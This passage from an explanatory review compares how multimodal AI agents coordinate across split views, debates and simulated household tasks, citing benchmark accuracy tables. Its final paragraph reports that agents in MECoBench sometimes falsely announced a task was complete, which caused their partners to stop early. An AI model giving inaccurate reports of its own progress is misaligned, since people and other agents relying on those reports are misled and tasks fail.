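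They then gave both images to a single agent:

| Model | Two agents, text only | One agent with both images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking | 68.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.6% | 64.6% |

Splitting the views between two agents lowered performance by 10 to 12 percentage points. This is probably the best available estimate of how much performance drops when a team passes on text instead of images, though it covers only two models and one kind of problem.

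But text alone can be enough. Pairs of people used the same kind of chat on 250 of the questions and got 95.2 per cent right, while the best pair of agents, based on Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking, got 71.8 per cent. Giving Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking both images would close only a little over a third of its gap with people.

People used about 200 words per conversation, while the agents averaged 438. The human pairs quickly settled on a few objects that both could see, then asked narrow questions about the rest. Gemini agents kept listing new objects. People recovered from 79 per cent of their mistakes, compared with 28 per cent for Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking and 8 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B. These recovery rates rely on another Gemini model's judgements, so the exact figures are less certain than the accuracy scores.

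Sikarwar and colleagues read 150 of Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking's failed conversations and found that only 20 per cent of the errors came from misreading an image. Another 46 per cent were errors in matching objects between the agents' views, as when the agents took two different chairs for the same one. The remaining 34 per cent involved directions and layout. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) offers a possible reason for the matching errors. Some models that judged a conversation between two people with different maps overestimated how much the two had in common, because they relied more on the maps than on what the people had told each other.

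Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking identified objects visible in both views 92 per cent of the time. It scored 46 per cent when it had to work out the direction of an object that only its partner could see, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Even the best models scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing when judging whether a floor plan matched the room, while people scored 94 per cent. Extra reasoning helped Gemini-3-Flash find shared objects and compare distances, but did not help with directions or floor plans. Sikarwar and colleagues suggest that agents first agree on shared landmarks, or exchange sketches.

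### When one model gets every image

A designer could avoid the conversation by forwarding every image to one agent. Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues (2026) in effect tested this in *MaRiO*. They call their benchmark multi-agent because the images show what two or three agents would see from different positions, but a single model receives all the images and answers 3,255 multiple-choice questions about distance, visibility, position and movement.

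| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 73.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.2% |
| Best open-weight model | 42.0% |
| Random choice | 23.9% |

People missed more than a quarter of the questions, so some are evidently hard or ambiguous. The models still did much worse, and nearly all of them were less accurate with three views than with two.

Redmond and colleagues also asked the same questions with one or all of the images removed. The closed models got worse, as expected. The open models' scores barely changed in some categories, so those models had made little use of the images there. A designer can run the same check on the pump company's system by removing the chart. If the analyst's answers stay the same, forwarding the chart achieves nothing.

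Reading a single chart is easier than combining several views of a room. In Yang and colleagues' test of image descriptions, GPT-5 answered nearly all questions correctly when it had the image. So forwarding the sales chart to the analyst is likely to help, but the results for rooms suggest that teams may struggle when they have to combine many photographs or camera feeds.

### Debates about images

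In a debate, every agent usually has the image already, and the aim is to gain from several readings of it. *M3MAD-Bench* compared debate with single agents on six sets of image questions, using 500 from each. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One direct answer | Vote on five answers | Plain debate | Debate with a different method per agent | Debate with assigned opposing sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
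| LLaVA-Next-7B | 19.0% | 16.8% | 22.0% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 44.2% | 47.6% | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 39.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 44.4% | 37.9% |

Debate worked best when each agent used a different method to analyse the image. Even then, it scored 0.1 to 6.0 points higher than the better of the two non-debate methods and used far more tokens. Forcing agents to take opposing sides mostly made the answers worse.

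The vote is a weaker baseline here than in the text experiments, probably because it relied on step-by-step reasoning, which did badly on questions about medical images. GPT-4o-mini got 39.6 per cent of them right when it answered directly, 14.4 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 18.0 per cent with the vote. One of the three agents in the most successful kind of debate answered directly, which may explain part of the debate's advantage. A vote on five direct answers would have been a fairer test.

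The paper's most striking example seems to contain a misprint. It reports that plain debate raised InternVL3-14B's score on visual puzzles from 40.2 to 54.2 per cent. But the model's reported average of 52.6 is correct only if the second score was 45.2, so the first two digits may have been swapped. The gain would then be 5 points instead of 14.

Outside evidence can make debate more useful. *DART* (2025) found that discussion between image-reading models often became unproductive. On the M3D benchmark, ordinary debate scored 2.7 per cent below the best single agent. DART uses disagreements between agents to decide when to call a specialised vision tool, which raised the team's score to 1.3 per cent above the single agent's. Both differences are small, but they fit the earlier finding that agents correct each other best when they have something independent to check.

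### Two agents in a simulated home

Physical tasks add another difficulty, because the scene changes while the agents are talking. In MECoBench, agents fetch objects and put them in the right places, for example to set a table. Each agent sees the room around it in four directions, but the agents normally send each other only text. Both agents can enter every room in one version of the 96 tasks, while in the other each is confined to its own rooms, so they have to meet to hand objects over.

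The table shows the share of tasks completed. For the shared rooms, the single agent and the pair had the same total number of steps.

| Model | One agent, all rooms | Pair, shared rooms | Pair, shared rooms, no messages | Pair, separate rooms | Pair, separate rooms, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 83.3% | 83.3% | 71.9% | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4% | 93.8% | 86.5% | 61.5% | 6.2% |
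| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3% | 80.2% | 58.3% | 36.5% | 7.3% |

Text messages clearly helped a lot, particularly when agents had to hand objects over. Adding a second agent helped less reliably. With messages and shared rooms, GPT-5.4's score rose from 85.4 to 89.6 per cent, a gain of four tasks, while Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell from 80.2 to 77.1.

The researchers measured what text leaves out by making one agent the leader and letting the other send it camera views along with written reports. Both models tested made faster progress overall with the images, but only Gemma4-31B completed more tasks, while Qwen3-VL-32B completed fewer. Text-only coordination therefore deprives a capable leader of useful information, while a weaker one may do better without the images. The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, so sharper ones might change the result.

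The agents also received a written list of places where each object might be. Without it, the Gemma4-31B pair's success in shared rooms fell from 83.3 to 22.9 per cent, even though the agents had 80 steps instead of 60. The high scores in the table therefore rely heavily on written hints, whereas a robot in a real home would often have to find things by sight.

Self-driving cars face a similar problem when another vehicle blocks their view. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models*, describe systems in which cars extend each other's field of view through dialogue between their onboard models. A written warning about a pedestrian behind a van could help, but the receiving car still has to work out where the pedestrian is relative to itself. Sikarwar and colleagues' agents were poor at converting between viewpoints in this way, even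 in a room where nothing moved.

False claims can also spread in physical tasks. In 1 to 1.5 per cent of MECoBench's runs, an agent wrongly announced that the task was complete. The other agents could then stop too early, and success in shared rooms fell by 73.7 per cent. A camera view of a half-set table, for example, would let another agent check such a claim, if it looked at the image before accepting the message.
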